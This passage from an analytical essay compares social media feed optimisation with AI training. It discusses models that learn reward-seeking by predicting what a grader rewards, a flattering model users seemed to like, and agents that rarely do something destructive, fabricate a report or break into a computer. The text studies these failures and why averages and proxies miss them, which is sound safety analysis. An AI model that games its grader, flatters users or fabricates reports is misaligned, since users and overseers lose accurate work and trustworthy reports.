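The total amount of training is the same in every row, so reward-seeking can become much more common without any increase in optimisation strength, measured by the computing used. A feed that applies one formula to one kind of decision has nothing really comparable.

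But doing the task as its developers intended is also a general strategy, and variety should favour it over narrow tricks for the same reason. To favour the intended behaviour over reward-seeking, developers need tasks on which only the intended behaviour scores well. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this is easy, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores just as well as one that does the right thing for its own sake.

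### Which inferences are sound

Evidence from both fields shows that an average can hide rare harm. Suppose an agent does something destructive in one task out of 10,000. This would barely change its average score, and developers would have to run about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If the agent performed 100 million tasks a day, it would do something destructive about 10,000 times a day.

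Good results on a proxy can't rule out a harm that nobody measured. OpenAI's users seemed to like the flattering model, and the number of comments on Facebook stayed higher under the formula that encouraged negative posts. Neither case required an unusually capable system.

We can't soundly infer a failure threshold for AI from social media data. Choosing one post from 1,500 candidates takes 9.1 bits, but this doesn't mean that a language model is safe below 9 bits or dangerous above, because the threshold depends heavily on the quality of the proxy. In Gao and colleagues' formula for picking the best of n answers, halving the coefficient for accumulated losses (β) quadruples the KL divergence at which the true score peaks. With the made-up values used earlier, this moves the peak from the best of about 1,400 answers to the best of about 200 billion.

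The small or null effects of feeds on political attitudes aren't reassuring about AI agents, because an agent can do damage without changing anyone's opinion, for example by fabricating a report or breaking into a computer. The attitude experiments are somewhat more relevant to chatbots, which may also influence what their users believe. But the experiments tested posts that people had written for a general audience, while a chatbot can write a new argument for each person and respond to their objections.
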